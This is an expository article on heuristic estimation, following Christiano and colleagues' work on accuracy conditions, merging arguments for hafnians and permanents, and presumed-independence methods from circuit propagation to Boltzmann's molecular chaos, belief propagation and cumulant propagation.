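The same argument works for several predictors at once, so no linear combination of them can improve a multiaccurate estimator. Similarly, multiplying a self-accurate estimator by a constant can't improve it. The estimator 2c₁ + c₂ isn't self-accurate, and multiplying it by 1.4 reduces its mean squared error from 4 to 3.2.

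Christiano and colleagues apply accuracy to a heuristic estimator by treating an argument as a program that performs the same calculation on whichever problem it is given. G is X-accurate if there is a short set of arguments such that G(Y | Π) is X-accurate whenever Π contains them, whatever else Π contains. The arguments must be short relative to the time needed to compute X, so that they can't force G to compute Y exactly. For G to be self-accurate, the product of its error given more arguments and its estimate given fewer must average to zero. This is close to error orthogonality, but with an actual average in place of the outer estimate.

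The Alignment Research Center describes iterated estimation and error orthogonality mainly as soundness conditions, which keep estimates consistent with one another. Accuracy can also be a completeness condition, because it requires the estimator to use the predictors.

### An earlier and stronger condition

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, had already studied a more demanding version. Kosoy's example is a bet on whether the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. The density of primes, corrected for the fact that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, gives a probability of a little over 20%. (The number is in fact 271 × 28,099.)

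Kosoy calls an estimator optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably lower mean squared error over the chosen distribution of problems. A closely related definition requires the estimator's error to be nearly uncorrelated with every function that a polynomial-time program can compute. Under suitable conditions, these estimators are well calibrated, and their estimates add and multiply much like probabilities.

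Kosoy proves that estimators unable to predict their own errors exist for problems where one can efficiently generate random examples along with unbiased estimates of the answers. The proof uses a program that generates many examples, tries every short program on them, and selects the one with the smallest error. This method is inductive, so the proof doesn't provide the deductive estimator that ARC wants.

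### Why the question remains open

Christiano and colleagues rejected accuracy as a replacement for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. One reason is that combining even simple estimates accurately can be computationally infeasible. They consider the arbitrary choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation. For example, if c₁ had a mean of 1 instead of 0, the estimator 3c₂ would be too low by 2 on average, even though the formula for Y and the estimator stayed the same. A single sum of square-root digits, or a single neural network, is not a random draw from any obvious distribution.

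They still think a good estimator should satisfy some formal version of the principle, and that such a property, together with linearity and respect for proofs, might be enough to determine how an estimator should behave. But in 2024 they had no version they found satisfactory. The following year, ARC turned to a more concrete test, which compares an estimator's mean squared error with that of random sampling. This test also averages over a distribution, here of randomly chosen questions about the same network.

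## Can several arguments be merged into one estimate?

Merging was easy for the square-root digits because each proof concerned a different digit, so the estimator could apply each correction separately. But arguments often overlap. If two arguments each raise an estimate by 10, the correct total increase could be 20, or only 10 if both contain the same information.

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues used merging to test the idea of accuracy, which requires an estimator's errors over a chosen distribution of problems to be uncorrelated with given predictors. They ran the test on two quantities that are simple to define but hard to compute.

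### Merging by linear regression

Suppose the arguments π₁, …, π_m, taken one at a time, give the estimates X₁, …, X_m of Y. Linear regression merges them into β₁X₁ + … + β_mX_m, with the coefficients that give the smallest mean squared error over the distribution. These coefficients satisfy one equation for each argument πᵢ:

β₁E[X₁Xᵢ] + … + β_mE[X_mXᵢ] = E[YXᵢ]

The equation means that the error of the merged estimate, multiplied by Xᵢ, averages to zero. The merged estimate is therefore accurate with respect to each separate estimate and any weighted sum of them. Since it is itself such a sum, it is self-accurate. The same reasoning applies to any subset of the arguments, so an estimator that always merges by regression is self-accurate no matter how many arguments it merges.

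Finding the coefficients is difficult because it requires E[XᵢXⱼ], which measures how much the estimates from arguments i and j overlap, for every pair of arguments.

### Products of normal variables

The first test quantity is the expected product of n jointly normal variables Z₁, …, Zₙ, each with mean 0. (Variables are jointly normal if every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve.) Estimating the average output of a circuit of additions and multiplications is a similar problem. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, but multiplications require expected products.

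Isserlis' theorem, from 1918, gives the answer in terms of covariances. For four variables it is

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Cov(Z₁, Z₂)Cov(Z₃, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₃)Cov(Z₂, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₄)Cov(Z₂, Z₃)

The sum has one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. The same rule holds for any even n, and for odd n the expected product is 0. This sum is called the hafnian of the covariance matrix. It has 3 terms for four variables, 945 for ten and about 3.2 × 10^23 for forty.

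In this setting, an argument specifies a set of pairings, and its estimate is the part of the sum that comes from those pairings, with every other term left at zero. A short argument can cover a large set. For example, an argument might split forty variables into ten blocks of four and consider only pairings within blocks. Each block has three possible pairings, so the argument covers 3^10 = 59,049 pairings, but its estimate can be computed by multiplying ten sums of three terms each. Christiano and colleagues allow any set that can be built up from single pairs using two operations. The first combines pairings of separate groups of variables, which multiplies the values. The second joins two non-overlapping sets of pairings of the same variables, which adds the values.

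They generate random problems by drawing every covariance independently from a standard normal distribution. Each term of the hafnian then has mean 0 and variance 1. The terms for two different pairings are uncorrelated, because at least one covariance appears in only one of them and is as likely to be negative as positive. So the average product of two arguments' estimates, E[XᵢXⱼ], is the number of pairings they share.

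Call the three terms for four variables A, B and C. Suppose one argument supplies A + B and another supplies B + C. Each covers two pairings, and they share one, so the equations for the coefficients are 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 and β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. Both coefficients are ⅔, and the merged estimate is

⅔(A + B) + ⅔(B + C) = ⅔A + 4/3 B + ⅔C

The regression estimate has a mean squared error of ⅓, compared with 1 for either argument alone. It still gives B too much weight and the other two terms too little, because regression can only scale each argument's total. In general, if two arguments each cover s pairings and share k of them, regression gives both the coefficient s/(s + k). The coefficient is 1 if they share no pairings and ½ if they are identical.

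### Counting the shared pairings

Counting the pairings that one argument covers is easy, and can be done by adding and multiplying as the argument is built up. Christiano and colleagues proved that counting the pairings that two arguments share is #P-hard. Their proof turns any logical formula with three-variable clauses into two arguments that share exactly one pairing for each solution of the formula.

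The construction assigns four normal variables to each occurrence of a logical variable in the formula. If these four are drawn as the corners of a square, each left corner pairs with a right corner, either straight across, which represents "false", or diagonally, which represents "true".

- One argument covers the pairings that treat every appearance of a logical variable the same way. There is one such pairing for each assignment of true and false.
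- The other argument covers the pairings that make every clause true. Each clause has seven such combinations out of eight, and this argument ignores whether a variable has the same value in different clauses.

A pairing that belongs to both sets is a consistent assignment that makes every clause true, which is a solution.

The earlier formula, (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₂ or x₄), has six places, so the construction uses 24 normal variables. One argument covers 16 pairings and the other covers 49. They share 13, which is also the number of the formula's 16 assignments that make it true. The regression coefficients are about 0.239 and 0.937, and anyone who knew them could calculate the 13. An efficient program for finding the coefficients would therefore give an efficient way to count the solutions of any such formula.

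This result covers only linear merges, and a more complicated way of combining two estimates might still be accurate and efficient. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no such method exists. They also conjecture that no polynomial-time heuristic estimator is both self-accurate and accurate with respect to all arguments of this kind. This second conjecture is stronger because an argument could include advice on how to merge it with others. They doubt that such advice would help, since the estimator would seem to need it for every pair of arguments.

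Both conjectures will be hard to prove, because a proof of either would also prove that P ≠ PP. If P = PP, computers could count shared pairings efficiently and regression would work.

### An approximate merge

Christiano and colleagues then relaxed the requirement. They call an estimate approximately accurate if the best correction from adding a multiple of a predictor is at most a small fraction ε of the estimate's typical size. They also require approximate self-accuracy. Otherwise, an estimate that was mostly random noise could pass, because any correction would be small compared with the noise.

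To estimate the overlap between each pair of arguments, the algorithm draws random pairings from the smaller set and checks what fraction also belong to the larger one. It then runs the regression with these estimated overlaps. Drawing random covariance matrices and averaging the products of the estimates would be much less efficient, because products of many normal variables vary enormously. The square of a product of 20 independent standard normal variables, for example, has a mean of 1 but a variance of about 3.5 billion.

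The number of samples needed depends on how nearly redundant the arguments are. Christiano and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to 1/σ⁴, where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of correlations between the arguments' estimates. For two arguments with correlation r, σ is 1 − r:

| Correlation between two arguments | σ | Factor 1/σ⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
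| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100,000,000 |

When two arguments are almost the same, the coefficients depend on the small difference between them, so a slight error in the estimated correlation can change the coefficients a great deal. If one argument covers the 59,049 pairings described above and another covers all but one of them, the factor is about 2 × 10^20. The factor grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the algorithm is efficient only for arguments that do not overlap too closely.

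Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, would probably remove the dependence on σ. But Christiano and colleagues believe the result might not be approximately self-accurate, because small errors with respect to individual arguments can add up when the coefficients are large. They left open whether any efficient algorithm can meet both requirements for every set of arguments.

### The permanent and VP ≠ VNP

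The second test quantity is the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, without using any column twice, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The permanent is a special case of the hafnian, with one variable for each row and one for each column. The covariance between a row variable and a column variable is the matrix entry in that row and column, and the covariance between two row variables or two column variables is zero.

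The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products (here 4 − 6 = −2). Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-hard, even for matrices of zeros and ones. He also conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP.

Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of the conjecture on 23 November 2026, with a version checked in Lean. The proofs concern algebraic circuits, which start from the matrix entries and constants and repeatedly add or multiply, reusing intermediate results as needed. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix needs at least

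2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations

for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives OpenAI's bound, which has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and notes that the best known circuits need about 2ⁿ operations. The gap is very wide. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, Anthropic's bound would not reach n³ until n was about 134 million.

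The theorem rules out an exact formula for the permanent that uses only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Any estimate computed with so few operations must be wrong for some large matrices, however many arguments it combines. The same holds for the hafnian, which includes the permanent as a special case.

The theorem doesn't prove that computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones takes more than polynomial time. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that an algebraic circuit must give the right answer for any numbers, while an ordinary program only has to handle zeros and ones and can manipulate them in any way. Nobody knows whether such a program could run in polynomial time. P versus NP is also open, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

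Christiano and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-hard to approximate the permanent of an n × n positive semidefinite matrix (the kind that can be a covariance matrix), even to within a factor of e^(0.577n). For n = 100, that factor is about 10^25.

### Three estimates from three presumptions

Christiano and colleagues derive three quick estimates of the permanent. An n × n matrix has n! permitted choices of entries, so the permanent is n! times the average product over a random permitted choice. Each estimate replaces that average of a product with a product of averages, which amounts to presuming that the chosen entries are independent:

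- **Row estimate.** Go through the rows and pick a random entry from each. If the picks are independent, the average product is the product of the row averages. For the example, this gives 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5.
- **Column estimate.** Do the same with the columns, whose averages are 2 and 3. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.
- **Whole-matrix estimate.** Pick each entry from anywhere in the matrix. The overall average is 2.5, so the estimate is 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 12.5.

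All three presumptions are false, since a permitted choice can't use any row or column twice. The row estimate allows two entries from the same column, the column estimate allows two from the same row, and the whole-matrix estimate allows both.

To test accuracy, Christiano and colleagues use matrices whose entries are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The row estimate is already self-accurate over this distribution. It equals the average permanent of all the matrices made by shuffling the entries within each row. In the example, the four such matrices have permanents 10, 11, 11 and 10, which average 10.5. The row estimate is therefore the best guess for someone who knows which entries are in each row but not their order. The column estimate is self-accurate for the same reason.

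### Adding or multiplying

Regressing the permanent on the row and column estimates gives each estimate a coefficient of nⁿ/(nⁿ + n!), which is ⅔ for n = 2. In the example, the merged estimate is ⅔ × (10.5 + 12) = 15, which is worse than either estimate alone.

The coefficients suit matrices whose entries average zero. For these matrices, the row and column estimates each capture part of the variation in the permanent, and if both are positive, the permanent is likely to be larger than either. In the example, both estimates are large mainly because all the entries are positive, and the regression counts this twice. The overestimate gets worse for larger matrices. For a ten-by-ten matrix of ones, the row and column estimates are both exact, but merging them by regression gives almost double the true permanent.

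Adding the whole-matrix estimate to the regression reduces the double counting. For two-by-two matrices, the merge becomes

row + column − whole + ½

where the ½ gives it the right mean. For the example, this is 10.5. But subtracting the whole-matrix estimate can make the result negative even when every entry of the matrix is at least 0, in which case the permanent can't be negative. An estimator that respects proofs must be able to accept an argument that rules out such estimates.

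Christiano and colleagues found a merge for matrices without negative entries that avoids this problem. Start with the whole-matrix estimate of 12.5. Requiring the entries to come from different rows changes it to 10.5, a factor of 0.84. Requiring them to come from different columns instead changes it to 12, a factor of 0.96. If the two corrections are independent, one can apply both:

12.5 × 0.84 × 0.96 = 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08

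So the product merge is row × column ÷ whole, with division in place of the subtraction. For matrices of zeros and ones, it follows from presuming conditional independence. If we pick n positions at random and all the entries there are 1, we presume that whether the positions are all in different rows is independent of whether they are all in different columns.

The two methods fail on different matrices:

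| Rows of the matrix | Permanent | Row | Column | Whole | Row–column regression | Three-way regression | Product merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (3, 4) | 10 | 10.5 | 12 | 12.5 | 15 | 10.5 | 10.08 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.5 | 2 |
| (4, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| (2, 0), (0, −2) | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2.67 | −3.5 | undefined |

The product merge does better on the three matrices without negative entries. On the last matrix, the product merge would divide by zero, while three-way regression comes fairly close.

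The product merge is not accurate, however. Over the sixteen two-by-two matrices of zeros and ones, the permanent averages 0.5, but the product merge averages 0.41 (counting the all-zero matrix as 0). Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution over which the merge has the right mean. They improved it for matrices of zeros and ones by changing the whole-matrix estimate so that no position can be picked twice. This raises the two-by-two average to 0.47, but the merge still isn't exactly self-accurate.

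One could force an estimator to be accurate and never negative on these matrices. For example, it might return the same constant for every matrix without negative entries and use regression for the rest, with the coefficients adjusted to restore accuracy. Christiano and colleagues reject such an estimator as artificial because it would ignore the row, column and whole-matrix estimates whenever a matrix has no negative entries.

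### Why Christiano and colleagues rejected accuracy

Their conclusion against accuracy rests partly on these two cases. For the hafnian, an exactly accurate merge is probably infeasible, even though the quantity is simple and the arguments just add up some of its terms, and they know of no approximate merge that is efficient in general. For the permanent, requiring accuracy can rule out a merge that is better motivated than the ones it allows. Accuracy concerns the effect of adding a multiple of a predictor, so it is poorly suited to merges that multiply.

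The permanent also illustrates their objection that the choice of distribution is arbitrary. If we fit the row–column regression to two-by-two matrices of zeros and ones, all equally likely, both coefficients fall from 0.667 to 0.514. The estimate for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) then falls from 15 to 11.6, although neither the matrix nor the arguments have changed. Christiano and colleagues want an estimate to depend only on the quantity and the arguments. The product merge meets that condition, but they have no formal property that singles it out as the right way to combine the three estimates.

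## How can presumed independence be turned into an algorithm?

The simplest way is to presume independence at every step of a calculation. Christiano and colleagues describe this rule for Boolean circuits, where the task is to estimate the fraction of inputs for which a circuit outputs 1.

### Passing probabilities through a circuit

Each input bit is 1 with probability ½. The algorithm works from the inputs to the output and gives every gate a probability that depends only on the probabilities p and q of the gate's two inputs:

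- AND: pq
- OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)
- XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

These formulas are exact if the gate's two inputs are independent. The running time is proportional to the number of gates, whereas computing the exact fraction is #P-hard.

Christiano and colleagues' example has three input bits, and its output is the XOR of two AND gates that share an input. The following gates give the same values as theirs:

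| Gate | Definition | Estimate | True fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B | z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| S | z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L | A AND S | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| R | B AND S | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output | L XOR R | 30/64 | 16/64 |

The only error comes at the last gate. L and R can be 1 only when S is 1, so they are both 1 on 16/64 of the inputs, while presuming independence gives 9/64. The difference of 7/64 is their covariance. The estimate is too high by twice that amount, because the XOR formula counts each missed overlap once for L and once for R. An argument that supplied this one covariance would make the estimate exact.

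A shared input doesn't always cause an error. A and S both depend on z₁, but z₃ makes S equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever z₁ is, so A and S are independent.

Another fault is that the rule's estimate depends on how the circuit is written. For two fair bits, the estimate is 1/2 for an XOR gate but 9/16 for the equivalent circuit (z₁ OR z₂) AND NOT (z₁ AND z₂). The rule also violates linearity. In the three-input example, the estimate is 3/8 with z₂ fixed at 0 and 1/2 with z₂ fixed at 1. The average of these is 28/64, but the rule's estimate when z₂ is not fixed is 30/64.

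The errors can also be almost as large as possible. Suppose a circuit computes SHA-256 twice on the same input and outputs 1 if the two results differ. The rule treats the two sets of 256 output bits as unrelated, so it estimates a probability of about 1 − 2^−256 that they differ, when the true probability is 0.

### Why circuits are the test bed

Christiano and colleagues regard this task as a generalisation of checking tautologies. One estimates how often a formula is true, rather than determining whether it is true for every input. Circuits are simpler than most mathematics because they contain no quantifiers such as "for every number". Christiano and colleagues hope that circuits will lead to more general arguments, as propositional logic led to first-order logic. If we knew how to pass uncertainty from gate to gate, we might be able to pass it similarly from one statement in an argument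 to the next. A circuit's output probability can also be too small to measure by sampling, like the probabilities of the rare failures that interest ARC.

The gate-by-gate rule takes no arguments, so it gives only the default estimate, G(Y | ∅). Cumulant propagation extends the rule by using arguments to choose which correlations to track.

### Fifteen billiard balls

Physicists have long used the same shortcut for moving particles. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 perfectly elastic balls, each with a radius of 1 centimetre, on a frictionless table of 1 metre by 2 metres. The balls start at random positions in the left half, each moving at 1 metre per second in a random direction. Christiano and colleagues ask how likely it is that most of the balls are in the left half after 20 seconds.

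Each of the 15 balls has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates, making 60 numbers in total, and their joint distribution soon becomes too complicated to describe. Christiano and colleagues therefore presume that different balls are independent. They keep the relationship between a single ball's position and velocity, so they need to track only one distribution over four numbers.

Between collisions, this distribution changes simply, because each ball moves in a straight line and bounces off the walls. To find how often a ball with a given position and velocity collides, one adds up the probabilities of all the positions and velocities with which another ball could hit it, then multiplies by 14 because there are 14 other balls. The laws of elastic collisions give the new velocities. A computer can track the distribution by dividing the four-dimensional space of positions and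 velocities into small cells.

After 20 seconds, each ball has an almost exactly 50% chance of being in a given half. If we again presume independence, the chance that most of the balls are in that half is also 50%. The calculation takes no longer for 10^20 gas molecules than for 15 balls.

The estimate leaves out a rare case. If all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down, at well-separated horizontal positions, they can stay in the left half for t seconds without colliding. The probability that one ball moves vertically enough for this is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the probability for all 15 is roughly proportional to 1/t^15. The algorithm leaves this case out because it gives every pair of balls a fresh chance to collide at each moment. Its estimate of the remaining bias towards the left half shrinks exponentially, which is eventually much faster than 1/t^15, so for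 large t nearly all of the true bias comes from the omitted case. The estimate of 50% is still very accurate, but an estimate of the difference from 50% would be far too small.

### Molecular chaos

Ludwig Boltzmann made the same presumption about gases in 1872, and physicists call it molecular chaos. Let f(v) be the density of particles with velocity v at some place and time. Boltzmann took the rate of collisions between particles with velocities v and w to be proportional to f(v)f(w). Collisions also produce particles with velocity v, so the net change in f(v) is a sum over possible collisions of

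f(v′)f(w′) − f(v)f(w)

weighted by how often each kind of collision occurs. Here v′ and w′ are the velocities that a collision turns into v and w.

Without the presumption of independence, the equation for one particle involves the joint distribution of two, the equation for two involves the joint distribution of three, and so on. Replacing the two-particle distribution with a product of one-particle distributions ends the chain at the first step.

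The presumption can fail badly even when every single-particle distribution looks ordinary. Suppose someone reverses the velocity of every billiard ball after 20 seconds. The balls then retrace their paths, and 20 seconds later all 15 are back in the left half. An algorithm that tracked only single-ball distributions would still predict about 50% in the left half, because the balls' return depends on relationships between them that the algorithm doesn't track. Josef Loschmidt raised this objection to Boltzmann's theory in 1876.

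### When molecular chaos is a theorem

In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that molecular chaos holds for a short time in a dilute gas of hard spheres. As Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, the particles start out essentially independent. In the limit where their number tends to infinity and their diameter tends to zero, with the average time between a particle's collisions held fixed, the joint distribution of any fixed number of particles remains a product of separate distributions.

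Correlations could spoil this only if particles whose histories already overlap collide. Such a collision closes a loop on a diagram of the collisions. The particles would need very precise velocities to meet again, so these events become negligible as ε shrinks. *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) likewise explains that the collisions that matter are between uncorrelated particles, even after correlations have arisen elsewhere in the gas.

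Lanford's proof covers only a fraction of the average time between collisions, which is about a billionth of a second for a gas under everyday conditions. The proof adds up the contributions of all possible collision histories, and over longer periods there are too many histories for the sum to converge. In the billiard example, a ball collides roughly once every three seconds after the balls have spread out, so 20 seconds would be far longer than such a proof could cover.

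Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed this restriction in 2024. They divided time into short layers. In each layer, they separated out the part of the distribution in which particles are independent, which Boltzmann's equation describes, and expanded only the remaining correlations. Each additional loop multiplies the number of possible histories by at most a power of ln(1/ε), but it multiplies their total weight by a positive power of ε. When ε is small, the power of ε outweighs the logarithmic factor, so the loops become negligible.

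Their theorem holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a smooth solution. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (2026) treats particles with short-range forces instead of hard spheres. Bodineau and colleagues say that the problem is fully open for forces of unlimited range and that dense fluids are far from understood. The theorems concern a limit of infinitely many particles, so they don't give an error bound for 15 balls.

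### Mean-field approximation

For systems in equilibrium, the corresponding method is called naive mean field. The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each of N spins is +1 or −1. Two neighbouring spins have energy −J if they agree and J if they don't, and configurations with lower energy are more probable. Calculating an average exactly means summing over 2^N configurations. Naive mean field instead approximates the joint distribution by a product of N separate ones, and chooses the product that minimises a quantity called the free energy. The average value mᵢ of spin i then satisfies

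mᵢ = tanh((hᵢ + J × sum of mⱼ over the neighbours j of i) / T)

where T is the temperature and hᵢ is any outside magnetic field. One can start with a guess for the averages and apply the equation repeatedly. According to *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019), the approximation keeps the mean of the neighbours' combined effect on a spin and neglects its fluctuations.

If every spin interacts weakly with every other, the fluctuations cancel and the method becomes exact as N grows. It is much less accurate when each spin has few neighbours. *Random Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Malatesta, 2019) compares the method's predictions with exact results. On a square grid, the method predicts that the spins will align spontaneously below a temperature of 4J, but the true threshold is about 2.27J. On a line, it predicts a threshold of 2J, but there is none.

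However, the method has guarantees that the gate-by-gate rule lacks. It always gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the total weight of all configurations, and *The Mean-Field Approximation* (2018) proves an explicit bound on its error for general networks.

### Belief propagation

Mean field overcounts influence between neighbours. A positive spin i raises the average of its neighbour j, which then raises the average of i as if j had been positive for some other reason. Belief propagation avoids this by calculating a separate message from i to each neighbour j, leaving out whatever came from j. *Stochastic Loop Corrections to Belief Propagation for Tensor Network Contraction* (2026) gives the update rule:

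Mᵢ→ⱼ(xⱼ) ∝ sum over xᵢ of φᵢ(xᵢ) × ψᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) × (product of Mₖ→ᵢ(xᵢ) over the neighbours k of i other than j)

Here φᵢ is the weight that xᵢ has on its own, ψᵢⱼ is the weight for a pair of linked values, and ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to 1". The estimated probability of each value of xᵢ is proportional to φᵢ(xᵢ) times all the messages arriving at i.

When we multiply the messages, we presume that the neighbours of i are independent once we know xᵢ. This is conditional independence, as in Tao's "advanced heuristic". If the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops, the presumption is correct, because removing i splits the network into branches that are not otherwise connected. Each message then summarises a whole branch exactly, and we can calculate all the messages by working from the ends of the tree inwards and then back out.

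For example, take three bits. On its own, x₁ has odds of 3 to 1 in favour of being 1, while x₂ and x₃ have no preference. Any two linked bits have a weight of 3 if they agree and 1 if they differ. In the chain, x₁ is linked to x₂ and x₂ to x₃. The triangle adds a link between x₁ and x₃. The probabilities of being 1 are:

| Network | Bit | Exact | Naive mean field | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
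| Chain | x₁ | 75.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Chain | x₂ | 62.5% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Chain | x₃ | 56.3% | 62.5% | 56.3% |
| Triangle | x₁ | 75.0% | 93.2% | 79.8% |
| Triangle | x₂ or x₃ | 66.7% | 84.7% | 69.9% |

Belief propagation is exact on the chain but overconfident on the triangle. Evidence about x₁ passes through x₂ and x₃ and returns to x₁, where the algorithm counts it again as if it were new.

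*Belief Propagation Converges to Gaussian Distributions in Sparsely-Connected Factor Graphs* (2026) illustrates this with an idea it credits to Yair Weiss. A network with loops can be unwrapped into a tree in which the same variable appears many times, and the messages are the same in both. Belief propagation on the triangle therefore gives the right answer for a long chain containing many separate copies of x₁, each with its own evidence.

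One remedy is to treat short loops exactly. *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* (2026) does this by enlarging the group of variables that each message covers. The result is exact if the groups are large enough to cover every loop. Otherwise it is approximate, and the messages might never converge.

Longer loops usually contribute less. In the loop expansion for networks like the triangle, a single loop of L links contributes u^L, where u measures the strength of the links. In this example u is ½, so a triangle contributes 1/8 and a loop of 20 links contributes about one millionth.

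This is why belief propagation often works on large random networks. Malatesta explains that, if the average number of links per variable stays fixed at some c above 1, typical loops in a network of N variables are about ln N/ln c links long. With a million variables and c = 3, that is about 13 links. The network around a typical variable is therefore a tree out to some distance, and the estimates can be accurate if correlations die away over that distance. Circuits that people design aren't guaranteed to have this local tree structure, since the branches of a split signal can rejoin a few gates later, as those of S do in the three-input example.

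### The cavity method and random satisfiability

This approach has had its greatest success on a problem about random logical formulas. Each clause contains three of N variables, chosen at random and negated at random, and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. A random assignment satisfies any given clause with probability 7/8. If there are α clauses per variable and we treat the clauses as independent, we expect 2^N × (7/8)^(αN) solutions, which is below 1 once α exceeds about 5.19. But the clauses share variables, and large random formulas stop having solutions at a lower ratio.

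In *The random K-satisfiability problem* (2002), Mézard and Zecchina used the cavity method from physics to calculate this threshold as about 4.267. The method removes a clause, leaving a "cavity". The clause's three variables are then typically far apart in the remaining network, at a distance that grows like ln N, so one presumes they are independent. Putting the clause back gives an equation for how each part of the network affects the next.

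Distance between variables isn't always enough to justify presuming independence. Mézard and Zecchina found that, for ratios between 3.921 and 4.267, solutions exist but the possible configurations fall into many separate clusters. Two distant variables can be correlated because both depend on which cluster the whole system is in, and ordinary belief propagation may fail to converge. They therefore presume independence only within a cluster. *Survey propagation*, by Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina, describes the resulting algorithm, whose messages are surveys of the ordinary messages across clusters.

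To find a solution, the algorithm calculates the surveys, fixes the variable with the strongest bias, simplifies the formula and repeats. Mézard and Zecchina tested it on formulas with up to 100,000 variables at a ratio of 4.2, and a single run was usually enough. *A New Look at Survey Propagation and its Generalizations* notes that other local search methods typically fail this close to the threshold.

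Mézard and Zecchina acknowledged that the cavity method wasn't rigorous, but exact methods had confirmed its predictions for a related problem in which each clause is an XOR. Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun later proved that the cavity method gives the correct satisfiability threshold when the clauses are long enough.

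## How does cumulant propagation work, and why can it give impossible answers?

In cumulant propagation, the arguments supplied to the estimator determine which relationships to keep, whereas belief propagation and the billiard-ball calculation each follow a fixed rule. Christiano and colleagues define cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits, which start from constants and input numbers and repeatedly add or multiply two earlier values. The task is to estimate a circuit's average output when its inputs z₁, z₂, … are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

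### Propagating means

The simplest version of cumulant propagation is the gate-by-gate rule for Boolean circuits, with means in place of probabilities. For a sum, it adds the means, which is exact. For a product, it multiplies them, which presumes that the factors have zero covariance.

Mean propagation gives the wrong mean for the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂). The factors have means 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0 × 1 = 0. The product expands to z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂², where the first three terms average 0 and the last averages 1, so the true mean is 1. The estimate is wrong because z₂ appears in both factors. For the same reason, mean propagation estimates the average of z₂² as 0.

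### Propagating covariances

A better version also keeps an estimated covariance for every pair of values, including the covariance of each value with itself, which is its variance. If U, V and W are values in the circuit, the main rules are:

- Cov(U + V, W) = Cov(U, W) + Cov(V, W)
- E[UV] = E[U]E[V] + Cov(U, V)
- Cov(UV, W) ≈ E[U]Cov(V, W) + E[V]Cov(U, W)

In the example, the covariance of z₂ with itself is 1. Adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, so Cov(1 + z₂, z₂) is also 1. Since z₁ is independent of z₂, Cov(1 + z₂, z₁ + z₂) is 1 too. The estimated mean of the product is therefore 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

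Only the third rule involves a guess. It is exact if U, V and W are jointly normal, which the method assumes. Christiano and colleagues make this assumption because the joint normal has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same means and covariances, and because it is unclear whether a departure from normality should raise or lower the estimate. The same assumption gives a formula for the variance of a product.

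Wu describes covariance propagation as alternating between two operations. One calculates the exact effect of the next step. The other replaces the resulting distribution with the closest joint normal, which is the one with the same means and covariances. ("Closest" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.)

The assumption can fail when products feed into further products. Consider two circuits for z₁²z₂², whose true mean is 1:

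- One circuit calculates z₁z₂ and squares it. Covariance propagation gives z₁z₂ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it estimates the mean of the square as 0² + 1 = 1.
- The other circuit calculates z₁z₂, multiplies it by z₁, and multiplies the result by z₂. Covariance propagation estimates the mean as 0.

The second estimate goes wrong because it depends on z₁z₂, z₁ and z₂ together. Any two of them have zero covariance, but the product of all three averages 1, and covariances don't measure this kind of three-way relationship.

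### What cumulants measure

Cumulants extend covariance to any number of variables. The joint cumulant of X₁, …, Xₙ, written κ(X₁, …, Xₙ), is defined by the partition formula:

E[X₁X₂…Xₙ] = sum, over every way of dividing the n variables into groups, of the product of the groups' cumulants

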